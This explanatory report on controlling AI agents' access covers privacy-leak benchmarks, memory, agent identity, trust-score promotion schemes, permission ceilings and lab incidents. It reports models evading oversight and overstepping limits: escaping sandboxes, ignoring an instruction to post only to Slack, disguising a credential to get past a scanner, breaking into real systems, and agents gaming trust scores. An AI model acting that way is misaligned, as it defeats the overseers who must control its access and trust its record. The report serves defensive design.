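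The nine models disclosed at least one private item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also left out nearly half of what recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% of the needed items and disclosed something private in 27.8% of cases. Models leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and private information that reaches a manager can hurt an employee.

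Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced disclosures to 21.3% of cases, but the share of needed items it passed on also fell, to 81%. Disclosures were nearly twice as common when the user pointed the agent to relevant sources without first checking them for sensitive content. A finance lead might do this by writing "use the client file and the costing sheet", thinking she was being helpful.

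The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Another model wrote the test material and judged the results, and it agreed with people in 83% to 91% of cases. Small differences between the tested models therefore mean little.

Newer models have done better in the salary-database test by Yang and colleagues, which gives separate scores out of 100 for protecting private data and for helping authorised people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helpfulness, so it would often refuse the finance lead too. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for helpfulness, though its privacy score had been 99.7 in the first of ten rounds. GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness, which suggests that the trade-off between the two need not be as sharp as it was in earlier models.

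Even so, a model that withholds confidential information is only a backup. The company still needs to keep the costing sheet away from an agent that answers contractors, because it can't take back a salary figure once a contractor has seen it.

### Shared memory and harmless facts

Memory carries what an agent learned in one conversation into another. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that Claude's notes belong to the channel, not to a person. Notes from public channels are available across the workspace, and each private channel keeps its own. Anthropic says that if a team makes a public channel private, the workspace notes Claude has already saved stay shared until someone asks an owner to delete them. A team that makes its channel private because the discussion has become sensitive might easily miss this.

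Notes can also outlast the access that produced them. If an administrator disconnects the client's file, a saved note that the account makes £42,000 a year remains. Anyone in the channel can add or correct notes, which helps to fix mistakes but also lets a careless or hostile member add a false one. Anthropic expects attackers to target the agent's memory, because the agent would reload a planted instruction each time it started.

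Personal assistants raise a milder version of the problem. Claude's chat and Cowork share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud, though Anthropic says Cowork sessions on the user's own computer don't use it. So a user who gives a cloud session one folder also gives it what she has told Claude elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says users can see and delete these memories, and that Claude doesn't save subjects such as health by default. In group chats, Microsoft's Copilot shows the person asking a preview if its reply may draw on her personal memory.

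Combining facts is harder to control because nobody has to break a rule. Suppose the firm lets everyone see that the client's account costs £198,000 in salaries, that two junior analysts and one consultant work on it full time, and that every junior analyst earns £52,000. Subtracting the two analysts' pay shows that the consultant earns £94,000, even though her salary doesn't appear in any document the colleague can open.

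A curious colleague could always have worked this out, but only by finding all three facts and seeing how they fit together. An agent may do it while answering an innocent question about costs. This ability to combine facts is also why firms connect agents to so many systems, and Anthropic says each connected system makes the others more useful. Checking permissions file by file won't prevent the disclosure, because the colleague is allowed to open all the files. Even the rule that limits answers to what everyone may see would allow the agent's answer. The firm would have to stop publishing one of the three facts or keep the agent from combining them. The tests by Fu's and Yang's groups don't measure this risk, since both decide in advance which items are sensitive.

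### Whose identity the agent should use

These cases leave companies to choose which account an agent works under. One approach is to treat the agent as an extension of its user. Microsoft says its agents generally act as the person who calls them and gain no new permissions, so a company can rely on its existing access rules. Tenable recommends this arrangement wherever the task allows it.

Anthropic, which offers both arrangements, gives two reasons why acting as the user fails in a shared channel. Several people may be directing the agent, and no one person's permissions are always right. The agent may also run a scheduled job long after the person who requested it has logged off. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can cut off all its access by revoking one identity, and other systems' logs show which actions were the agent's. Anthropic now advises using Claude Tag, which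 has a separate identity, for team work, and Cowork, which uses the user's own connectors, for personal work.

Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, goes further and says companies should trust an agent less than the person using it, in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. An agent may use old permissions that its user still has but doesn't use, and may find connections that the user would miss. Scott has a commercial interest because Immuta sells controls of this kind, but the PocketOS agent had used a forgotten token in much the way he describes.

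A company can decide separately whose identity an agent uses and how much the agent can access, but the argument treats these as one choice. Copilot acts as its user, but when the software works correctly, it can't read confidential mail that the user can. Claude Tag has its own identity and may be able to read far more than the person making the request. Giving an agent its own identity doesn't make it safer if an administrator has given it access to everything.

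The amount of access an agent has deserves attention before the name it acts under, because access determines how much damage the agent can do. The name matters more when something goes wrong. Scott points out that investigators can't learn who authorised an action from a log showing only that a service account read sensitive data. Silverlock proposes that each credential record the agent, the person it acts for and the task. That would solve Scott's problem when one person gives the order, but not in a channel, and Silverlock limits his model to tasks where the company has fixed a single source of authority beforehand. Government agencies have also begun to give advice on identity, but for now Anthropic expects the answer to be a blend of the two.

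### Access that outlives the work

Whichever identity a company chooses for an agent, someone has to remove the access afterwards. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reported in October 2026 on a Delinea survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an agent's use of sensitive data to the person who had authorised it.

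Of the employees who also responded, 76% said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Most knew they needed approval. Sixty percent had felt pressure to use AI with confidential information without knowing whether their employer allowed it. This is consistent with Microsoft's warning that staff will work around slow reviews, though people who skip a slow review might skip a quick one too.

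Delinea sells access controls, so it benefits if companies find these figures alarming. Help Net Security doesn't say how many people answered or how Delinea chose them. The 76% may include both someone who once pasted a work document into an unapproved chatbot and someone who connects an agent to the customer database every week. The 42% might include a company that removes all unused access each night rather than when each session ends. The survey is reasonable evidence that standing access is common, but weak evidence of how much harm it does.

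Almost all the leaders (99.7%) said they had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access. About half of the organisations checked access against the policy in real time, and fewer than one in five had noticed their latest case of excess access as it happened. Cancelling an agent's credentials may not be enough, because some organisations need more time to end a session that is already running.

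Silverlock proposes issuing credentials that expire with the task and removing some access sooner. In his example, a finance agent collects a payment report, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary. It can also open a support case with an outside company at first, but the software removes that ability as soon as the agent collects the report, before the model sees any of it. When the agent later follows a hidden instruction in one of the ledgers to attach the full account history to a support case, the request fails. The agent can still post its summary, but only as figures in a fixed format with no space for free text. This is a proposed design, not a test result, and it suits a nightly job better than an open question in a channel.

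Silverlock would also use the logs to adjust later grants. If many runs succeed without using a permission, the system proposes removing it. If a refusal keeps blocking legitimate work, the system proposes widening the grant. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and any change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns against relying on the counts alone, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

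Anthropic's advice on Claude Tag is harder to follow. It says the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later, but the same article advises companies to begin with a few channels, read the logs and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". Starting with generous access may well get the most work out of an agent in its first month. But 42% of leaders report having no automatic way to remove access, so a company that plans to cut back later should first check that it can do so.

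## A scoring scheme that widens and narrows an agent's permissions

Silverlock's logs can provide evidence that an agent needs more or less access, but a person still has to judge how much evidence is enough. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* (AWS, 2026) proposes replacing much of that judgement with a score. Software updates the score after every action, widens the agent's permissions if the score stays high, and narrows them as soon as something goes wrong. AWS gives reasons for this design but reports no trial results.

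### Five measures and four tiers

The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. It is a weighted average of five measures, shown here with figures for an imaginary agent:

| Measure | What it covers | Weight | Agent's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether tasks come out as expected | 25% | 92 | 23 |
| Safety | Whether the agent keeps to its limits and permitted tools | 20% | 100 | 20 |
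| Consistency | How closely its use of tools follows its usual pattern | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Compliance | Whether it reasons before acting and respects guardrails | 20% | 95 | 19 |
| Efficiency | Whether it avoids needless retries and waste | 15% | 80 | 12 |
| **Total** | | 100% | | **92** |

The score places the agent in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
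|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | None, as every new agent starts here | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

The imaginary agent's score of 92 is within T4's range, but an agent in T3 can't move up to T4 with that score, because promotion requires five points more than the bottom of the range. An agent already in T4 would stay there with a 92. The five-point margin stops an agent whose score hovers around 91 from gaining and losing access several times a day.

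The score also has to stay above the entry mark for the whole 50-action window. If AWS means 50 successive scores, a promotion draws on 99 actions, because the first score already covers 50. But neighbouring scores share 49 of their 50 actions, so the 50 scores amount to only about two separate tests.

AWS offers its weights as a starting template without explaining them, and they can produce odd results. A T3 agent that got every task wrong but scored 100 on everything else would total 75 and keep its tier. In practice the other measures would probably fall too, because an agent that keeps failing will also keep retrying. But only safety has its own minimum, and a company that uses an agent for invoices would want one for accuracy as well.

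Consistency is harder to interpret. A change in how an agent uses its tools may mean that an attacker has taken control of it, or that somebody gave it a new kind of job. A promotion also gives the agent new tools, and its first use of them could look like drift.

Access and autonomy also rise together across the tiers, as they do in AWS's scoping guide, so no tier fits an agent that has wide access but needs approval for every command.

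*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a similar rule in simulation. It calculates a score as 0.5 times trust, plus 0.3 times stability, minus 0.2 times risk, and an agent moves among six levels of authority as its score changes. These weights are also design choices that were not calibrated against real agents, and the levels are not tied to actual permissions. Anyone who adopts either scheme will have to test whether agents with higher scores do less damage in their own setting.

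### Quick demotion and the safety floor

An agent gains permissions slowly but can lose them immediately. Even if its total score is high, AWS demotes it when its safety score drops below a separate minimum or when the software detects a prompt injection.

The floor is there because an agent can have a high average despite a bad score in one area. An agent that scored 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would average 80, which is enough for T3. AWS publishes no number for the floor, so each company has to choose one. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework that combines ten scores into one, deals with the same problem by capping the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or lower.

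Human operators can also lower the safety score by rejecting actions the agent proposes. The share they reject limits the score, so if they reject 30%, it can't exceed 70. The imaginary agent's safety score would then fall by 30 points and its total by a fifth of that, from 92 to 86. If the agent were in T4, it would lose that tier.

This works only if operators pay attention. By Anthropic's counts, users of Claude Code approve 93% to 97% of permission prompts, and at those rates the cap would lower an agent's total by at most 1.4 points. The warning also weakens as the agent rises, because in T4 people review actions only afterwards and have few proposals to reject. They can still override what the agent did, and AWS counts those overrides too.

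The software also tests the agent by mixing invented cases with known answers into a small share of its work. It checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and avoided forbidden ones, which is easier to judge than the wording of a reply. If safety falls below the floor, the software narrows the agent's permissions and restores its last stable version. Restoring that version helps if an update caused the problem, and the narrower permissions limit the damage if something else did.

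An outsider may be able to take away an agent's permissions by getting a known injection phrase into its work, because a single match blocks the action and lowers the agent's score. For most companies, this is a smaller problem than an agent that keeps its permissions during a real attack, but a business that depends on its agent would need a plan for the hours when the agent can only read.

### Enforcement outside the agent

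AWS checks each action twice. The first check runs inside the agent's own program and looks for warning signs such as injection phrases, passwords in a tool's input, destructive commands and overconfidence. This check is fast, and AWS expects it to miss things.

The second check runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway looks up the agent's tier at every tool call and refuses any call that no rule permits. A single "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. While an agent is on probation, a forbid rule blocks it from writing, executing and deleting. Promotion removes that rule, and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides blocked tools from the agent, so it is unlikely to try them.

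Unlike Yue's instruction to wait, a rule in the gateway doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. AWS's emergency stop is a single rule that denies every tool call and typically takes effect within seconds.

The scheme controls only requests that go through the gateway. If an agent finds a working token and can reach the network, as the PocketOS agent did, its tier makes no difference.

A gate can also fail without anyone noticing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building an approval queue for decisions that only a person should make. An audit later found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. Jarmak recommends breaking a gate on purpose, in a contained environment, and checking whether a rejection stops the action.

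Immediate demotion also has to cover actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when its trading limit falls. Software that treats approval as final will send the order anyway. Shajari numbers each version of the agent's permissions, and the last checkpoint rejects any order approved under an old number. A prototype did this correctly with a simulated broker, but Shajari hasn't tested it with a real queue or broker.

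### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 50 actions without a failure. Let *p* be the chance that any one action fails. If the actions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

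*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For long records, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of actions. After 50 clean actions, an agent could still have a failure rate of 5.8%, which would mean about 12 mistakes a day if it took 200 actions a day. If one of the 50 had failed, the bound would be 9.1%.

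Even these figures make continuous monitoring look more reliable than it is. The formula applies to 50 actions chosen in advance, but a moving window gives a flawed agent another chance to pass after every action. An agent with a 5.8% failure rate would complete its first clean run of 50 after about 330 actions on average. Promoting it at that point would mean judging it on its luckiest stretch so far. AWS's entry mark of 96 doesn't even require a perfect run.

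The tasks often aren't independent either. An agent that files 50 invoices may have handled ten from each of five suppliers, with each supplier using a single layout. If the agent gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the company has seen only five tests, and the upper bound rises to 45%. Real work usually falls somewhere between this case and full independence, but it's hard to say where without looking at how similar the tasks are.

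The formula also depends on somebody noticing each failure. Jarmak points out that a command to restart a service can finish without an error even though the service never recovers. A programmer may accept a change that breaks the product a week later. Unless someone later corrects the record, both count as successes.

Rare but severe harm is the hardest to rule out. An agent that deletes a live database once in every 10,000 actions, on average, would still have a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 actions without doing so. A company would need to see nearly 30,000 actions without a deletion to put the upper bound on the deletion rate at 1 in 10,000. Few teams will collect that many comparable actions before the agent changes.

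An average also gives such a failure too little weight. If accuracy is the share of actions the agent gets right, deleting a database lowers accuracy by two points and the total by half a point, the same as misspelling a customer's name. The safety floor may catch the deletion, but only after it has happened.

Attackers can also rewrite a message twenty times until it works, so an agent's failure rate on ordinary email is a poor guide to how often it will fail against them.

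Jarmak concludes that a local record can't justify wider autonomy for some actions, even if every result so far has been good. In Jarmak's own setup, the agent may restart services without asking, but it needs confirmation each time before deleting a branch, deleting folders recursively or overwriting shared history, no matter how many routine successes it has had.

### A separate record for each kind of work

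AWS gives each agent one score, so good results in one kind of work can earn it permission for another. The problem is clearest at the first promotion, when an agent that could only read and list on probation can start writing with a score of just 46. AWS reduces the risk by requiring approval for high-risk writes in T2.

Jarmak would keep a separate record for each class of action. Hundreds of clean restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace a system's passwords, since a mistake there may lock out the people who would have to fix it. Each class moves up one step at a time.

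Jarmak counts approvals without changes separately from other approvals. A reviewer might approve every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting the dates or the customer. The approval rate would be 100%, even though the agent would have gotten every query wrong on its own. Jarmak also keeps rejected and abandoned proposals in the total, because counting only the actions that went ahead would leave out many of the agent's worst proposals.

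One practitioner article that Jarmak cites suggests giving an agent more autonomy once people approve roughly 95% of its actions without changes, but the article has no measurements to support that number. Small samples make any such cutoff unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for a 90% approval rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100% with 10 actions, and from 82% to 95% with 100. Jarmak advises a team to decide first how large an increase in failures would change its mind, then work out how many actions it would need to detect an increase of that size.

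Other designs divide the record in a similar way. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess new customers on its own but can only draft contract terms, and a person has to handle the rest. Agents can't edit the settings for these levels, and the project's history records every change. The paper doesn't specify how an agent's results should raise or lower its level.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for that. An agent first observes, then drafts in a sandbox, then prepares work that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, each promotion requires the following for the skill in question:

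- People are correcting the agent less often than they were three evaluation periods earlier.
- The correction rate is below a set limit.
- Enough of its work passes a quality check, if the organisation has a reliable one.
- A named person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

An agent is automatically demoted if corrections become too frequent or its work becomes too unfamiliar. To be promoted again, it has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate couldn't fall below zero. A company would have to add an exception for this case.

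The human signature is useful because a person can know things that the score leaves out, such as a plan to move the agent to a more important customer next week. It adds little if the person approves every high score. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict which resources an action will affect and explain how they would undo it, before showing them the answer. Reviewers who can't do this may not understand the agent well enough to supervise it with fewer checks.

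Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent has become good at the job or that its reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend planting occasional errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Without such a test, approval fatigue could lower the correction rate enough to qualify the agent for a promotion.

Weber and Taneja work for a company, Pheo, and their pilot was small. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each part, with one model writing answers and another scoring them, and it never promoted or demoted an agent. It still shows how an average can hide a low score on one measure. When requests moved to a new subject, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770.

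### When the agent or its surroundings change

A record describes one version of an agent under one set of conditions. Jarmak says that whether to trust the agent has to be reassessed after a change to its model, prompts or harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). A change of reviewer may also call for reassessment, since the approval rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent.

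Shajari separates whether old evidence is still valid from whether it still applies. A test of last year's model is still valid evidence about that model, but it may reveal little about the one now in use. Yue's weeks with a small inbox also provided valid evidence, but it didn't apply to a mailbox large enough to trigger compaction.

Sandbox results need the same care. If a trading agent does well with simulated money, that supports claims about its strategy and its respect for limits. It is weaker evidence about live trading, where there may be too few buyers, the agent's own orders can move the price, and nobody can reverse a loss. Shajari suggests a move to small live trades under close watch, with further steps depending on the results. An agent wouldn't be allowed to place orders just because it was good at analysis, or to borrow money or trade derivatives just because it had succeeded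 with small trades in easily sold shares.

Conditions can also change while the agent stays the same. Tests run in a calm market may stop applying during a crash, in which case Shajari's system would cut the agent's limits or require approval for each trade. When the market calms down, the old evidence may apply again and the agent can recover its permissions. In a small set of controlled tests, the prototype narrowed and restored permissions correctly and left them unchanged after an unrelated change. Shajari didn't test gradually widening permissions from a low start.

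Sometimes only the stage of an agent's job changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it. Its model and tools stay the same, but a mistake would now affect other people. Zhang and Zhang want each grant of permission to list the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the agent's next action were within its limits.

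AWS does part of this. A change to an agent's prompt, settings or tool definitions triggers a new round of tests, which include prompt injections and requests to leak data. One unauthorised tool call in those hostile tests blocks the release. But AWS doesn't say whether the new version has to earn its tier again. If the score carries over, a T4 agent with a new prompt starts work with full access because of what the previous version did, and some of that version's actions count towards the score until the new one has taken 50 of its own. A company that rents its model may also not learn of every change the provider makes.

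Starting over after each change would be safer but could make promotion nearly impossible, because a team that updates its agent every two weeks may never collect 299 comparable actions for one version. Shajari proposes reconsidering only the evidence that depends on what changed, which is sensible if the team knows the dependencies. An agent probably shouldn't lose access to the calendar because it formats dates in a new way. But the case for starting over is strong when the model changes, since a new model could affect nearly everything the agent does.

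### When an agent earns its own promotion

The agent helps produce the evidence in all these schemes. It runs the tests whose results count in its favour, and in AWS's scheme it writes the reasoning that helps its compliance score. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), adds that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

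An agent under an attacker's influence could do honest work for a hundred actions, reach the top tier and only then cause harm. Until then, its record would look the same as a reliable agent's. If good conduct is enough to unlock dangerous permissions, anyone who can make the agent behave well for a while can unlock them.

Zhang and Zhang's scheme puts a fixed limit on an agent's permissions. When a person grants access, she sets the most that the agent may do under that grant, and the agent starts with less. The software can remove permissions at any time, but it can add them only on specified evidence, and it cuts back any increase that would exceed the limit. Only a new grant from the person can raise the limit, even if the agent's record is perfect.

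For a coding agent, the ceiling might cover editing one project, running its tests and publishing to a test server. The agent could start with editing and earn the other two. It would never earn access to the production database, however well it did.

Evidence then only helps decide how much of the permitted range the agent should use today. Even if the evidence is worthless or an attacker has invented it, the agent can't go beyond the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang argue that a company can therefore use fairly weak signals, such as test results and error rates, for the permission levels below the ceiling.

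According to one of their propositions, a scheme without such a limit guarantees no more safety than its highest stage allows if the agent's own conduct can satisfy the conditions for every stage. Even while an agent is on probation with narrow permissions, the company should plan for what it could do at the highest stage.

AWS's published scheme can promote an agent all the way to full access (T4) and does not require a person to approve promotions. By Zhang and Zhang's reasoning, the agent therefore has T4's blast radius from the first day, unless some of the evidence used to promote it is outside its control. A company could fix this with AWS's own components by writing a forbid rule that no promotion removes.

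It could also make the most dangerous step depend on something the agent can't bring about, such as a person's signature, an outside evaluation or a date. Zhang and Zhang show that such a requirement can block a permission while the condition is unmet, even if the permission lies below the ceiling. The signature in Weber and Taneja's scheme would do this, as long as the person signing doesn't rely entirely on the agent's account of itself.

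The proof that an agent stays below its ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- Every action that could have a protected effect goes through a monitor.
- The monitor's picture of what an action may do leaves nothing out.
- Helpers get no more access than the agent that uses them.
- A single grant has to justify each action, so an agent can't combine parts of two.
- The agent can't change the monitor or its records.

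The second is probably the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent with permission to run tests, whose software then gains a tool that sends data over the network. If nobody updates the monitor's information about the software, it applies its rules correctly to outdated information and classifies the next test run as harmless, while the results go to an outside server.

The proof also covers only individual effects, not the flow of information between them. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and send messages could leak the file without exceeding its ceiling.

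Zhang and Zhang offer no measurements and no general method for choosing the ceiling. A ceiling that is too high protects little, but people will keep interrupting their work to raise one that is too low. The person who raises it will probably look at the agent's record first, so her decision can rest on the same weak evidence, though it is at least a separate decision for which she is responsible.

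Permissions also tend to accumulate below the ceiling, because an agent rarely does anything to lose one it has earned. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces standing access and limits ordinary accidents, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker, since the agent can earn the permission back the same way.

### Permissions passed to other agents

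Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, which gives a restricted agent a way around its limits. An agent on probation can't delete a customer's account, but it could ask a T4 agent to do it. AWS prevents this by applying the lowest tier in the chain, so the gateway would treat the deletion as a request from a T1 agent and refuse it. Work that a T4 agent passes to a T1 helper is also limited to T1 permissions.

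A tier describes how much an agent may do, but not which records it may act on. Suppose one T3 agent handles support tickets and another handles payroll. If the support agent asks the payroll agent to change a salary, the lowest tier in the chain is still T3, so the rule wouldn't stop the request. The company would need another rule to block it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when an agent delegates part of its task, it pass on only the access that part needs. An agent preparing a sales report might let a helper read certain rows of one table, but not change them or open the rest. An attacker who took control of the helper could then reach only those rows. Zhang and Zhang require the same restriction, and their proof depends on it.

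An agent can be allowed to use a permission without being allowed to pass it on to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be good at its own job but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy, and they suggest that an outside checker then approve the transfer. They would allow standing access for routine work that is easy to undo. In hospitals or power networks, they would grant access only for the length of a task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

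If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, Tomašev and colleagues would cancel every active credential that depends on that agent, including those its helpers hold. Otherwise a helper could keep using access it got from an agent that has since lost its own. This is part of a proposed framework, and they don't report testing it.

Delegation also makes it harder to decide which agent's record should include a failure. Tomašev and colleagues hold an agent responsible for work it delegates, so it has to check the results. They also warn that an agent may unfairly lose its reputation by carrying out someone else's malicious instructions. AWS doesn't say whose score falls when a delegated action goes wrong. If only the helper's score falls, an agent could protect its own score by delegating risky work.

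## AI laboratories that widened, withdrew and restored access

AI laboratories use new agents on their own systems before customers get them, so they often face decisions about access first. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. It now gives that access routinely and says its developers are more productive as a result.

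### Why Anthropic widened access

Anthropic weighs how likely an agent is to fail, how much damage a failure could do, and what the company loses by not using the agent. It says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain skill and access. The company also gives up more by not using agents than it once did, because they can now do work that used to take a person or even a team. Anthropic concludes that using agents is worth the risk as long as it can limit the damage a failure could do.

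Expected damage can rise even as failures become rarer. If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times more damage, the expected loss is ten times larger. Anthropic doesn't say how many internal outages Claude has caused or how much time it has saved, so outsiders can't weigh one against the other. The decision may still be sound, since a company can usually restart an internal service.

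Anthropic acknowledges that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In April, it decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could cause too much damage.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught.

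In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The challenge's instructions are to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model found a way out after about an hour.

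OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did no obvious harm, but a confidential file could have spread the same way.

Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when the sandbox blocked them, before they could find its weakness. Their clean record could have been mistaken for evidence that the sandbox was secure.

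### Why checking single actions can miss the harm

In another case, the model learned that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner and told the user that this was why.

Checking each action separately would not reveal the problem here, because reading a file, running a short program and contacting a server are all normal steps for a coding agent. A reviewer has to read the blocked attempt together with what the model did next. The GitHub submission was also a normal action for a programmer, and was wrong only because of an instruction the model had received earlier.

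If a check catches 99% of forbidden attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns from each refusal will probably have a higher chance.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also receives past actions, but it decides on one action at a time.

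Users of OpenAI's monitor can resume the work if the alarm was false. The user presumably wants the task finished, and frequent false alarms could bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The company also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, after finding that its models got worse at this as sessions went on. This could help with failures like the one in Yue's inbox, though training can't restore an instruction that compaction has removed.

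### What OpenAI checked before restoring access

OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

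The replay is more useful than several weeks without an incident because it tests the safeguards against real failures. But OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught. It also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave the same way when it runs again. Because OpenAI had used these kinds of failures to improve the model and its safeguards, success on them is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

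The low-severity label is also debatable. In one case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments and failed. Neither attempt did serious damage, but a company deciding whether to restore access should also consider what would have happened if they had worked.

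### The test environment that wasn't closed

On 21 July, a day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that models in a separate test had escaped their sandbox and broken into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them. The long-running model had safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to restore access to it.

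It did prompt Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the tests, Claude was asked to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

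| Model | What it did to real systems | What it did when there were signs they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
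| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). That is reasonable for much of what happened, since the models had been given false information, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three incidents on different tasks can't establish a trend.

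Anthropic had run these models without the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure their full abilities and believed the environment was closed. The environment was not closed, so the models ran with neither a barrier nor safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards would have blocked what the models did.

The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. It had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. An agent's good record in a sandbox is weak evidence if nobody has checked that the sandbox is closed. Anthropic says it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the logs during them, and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

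Checking the settings would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it might not reveal an unknown flaw of the kind that OpenAI's models used to escape. To find such flaws, a laboratory also needs skilled people or agents to try to break out.

### Two more pauses at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each kind of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company's largest planned training run stayed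 on hold for longer.

OpenAI also set time limits for responding to suspicious activity. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. If a critical security limit has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If one period follows the other, an agent could continue for an hour, which is about how long the earlier model took to leave its sandbox. Monitoring at this speed can interrupt a long attack, but it is too slow to prevent something like the deletion of the PocketOS database, which took nine seconds, so limits on what the agent can reach are still necessary.

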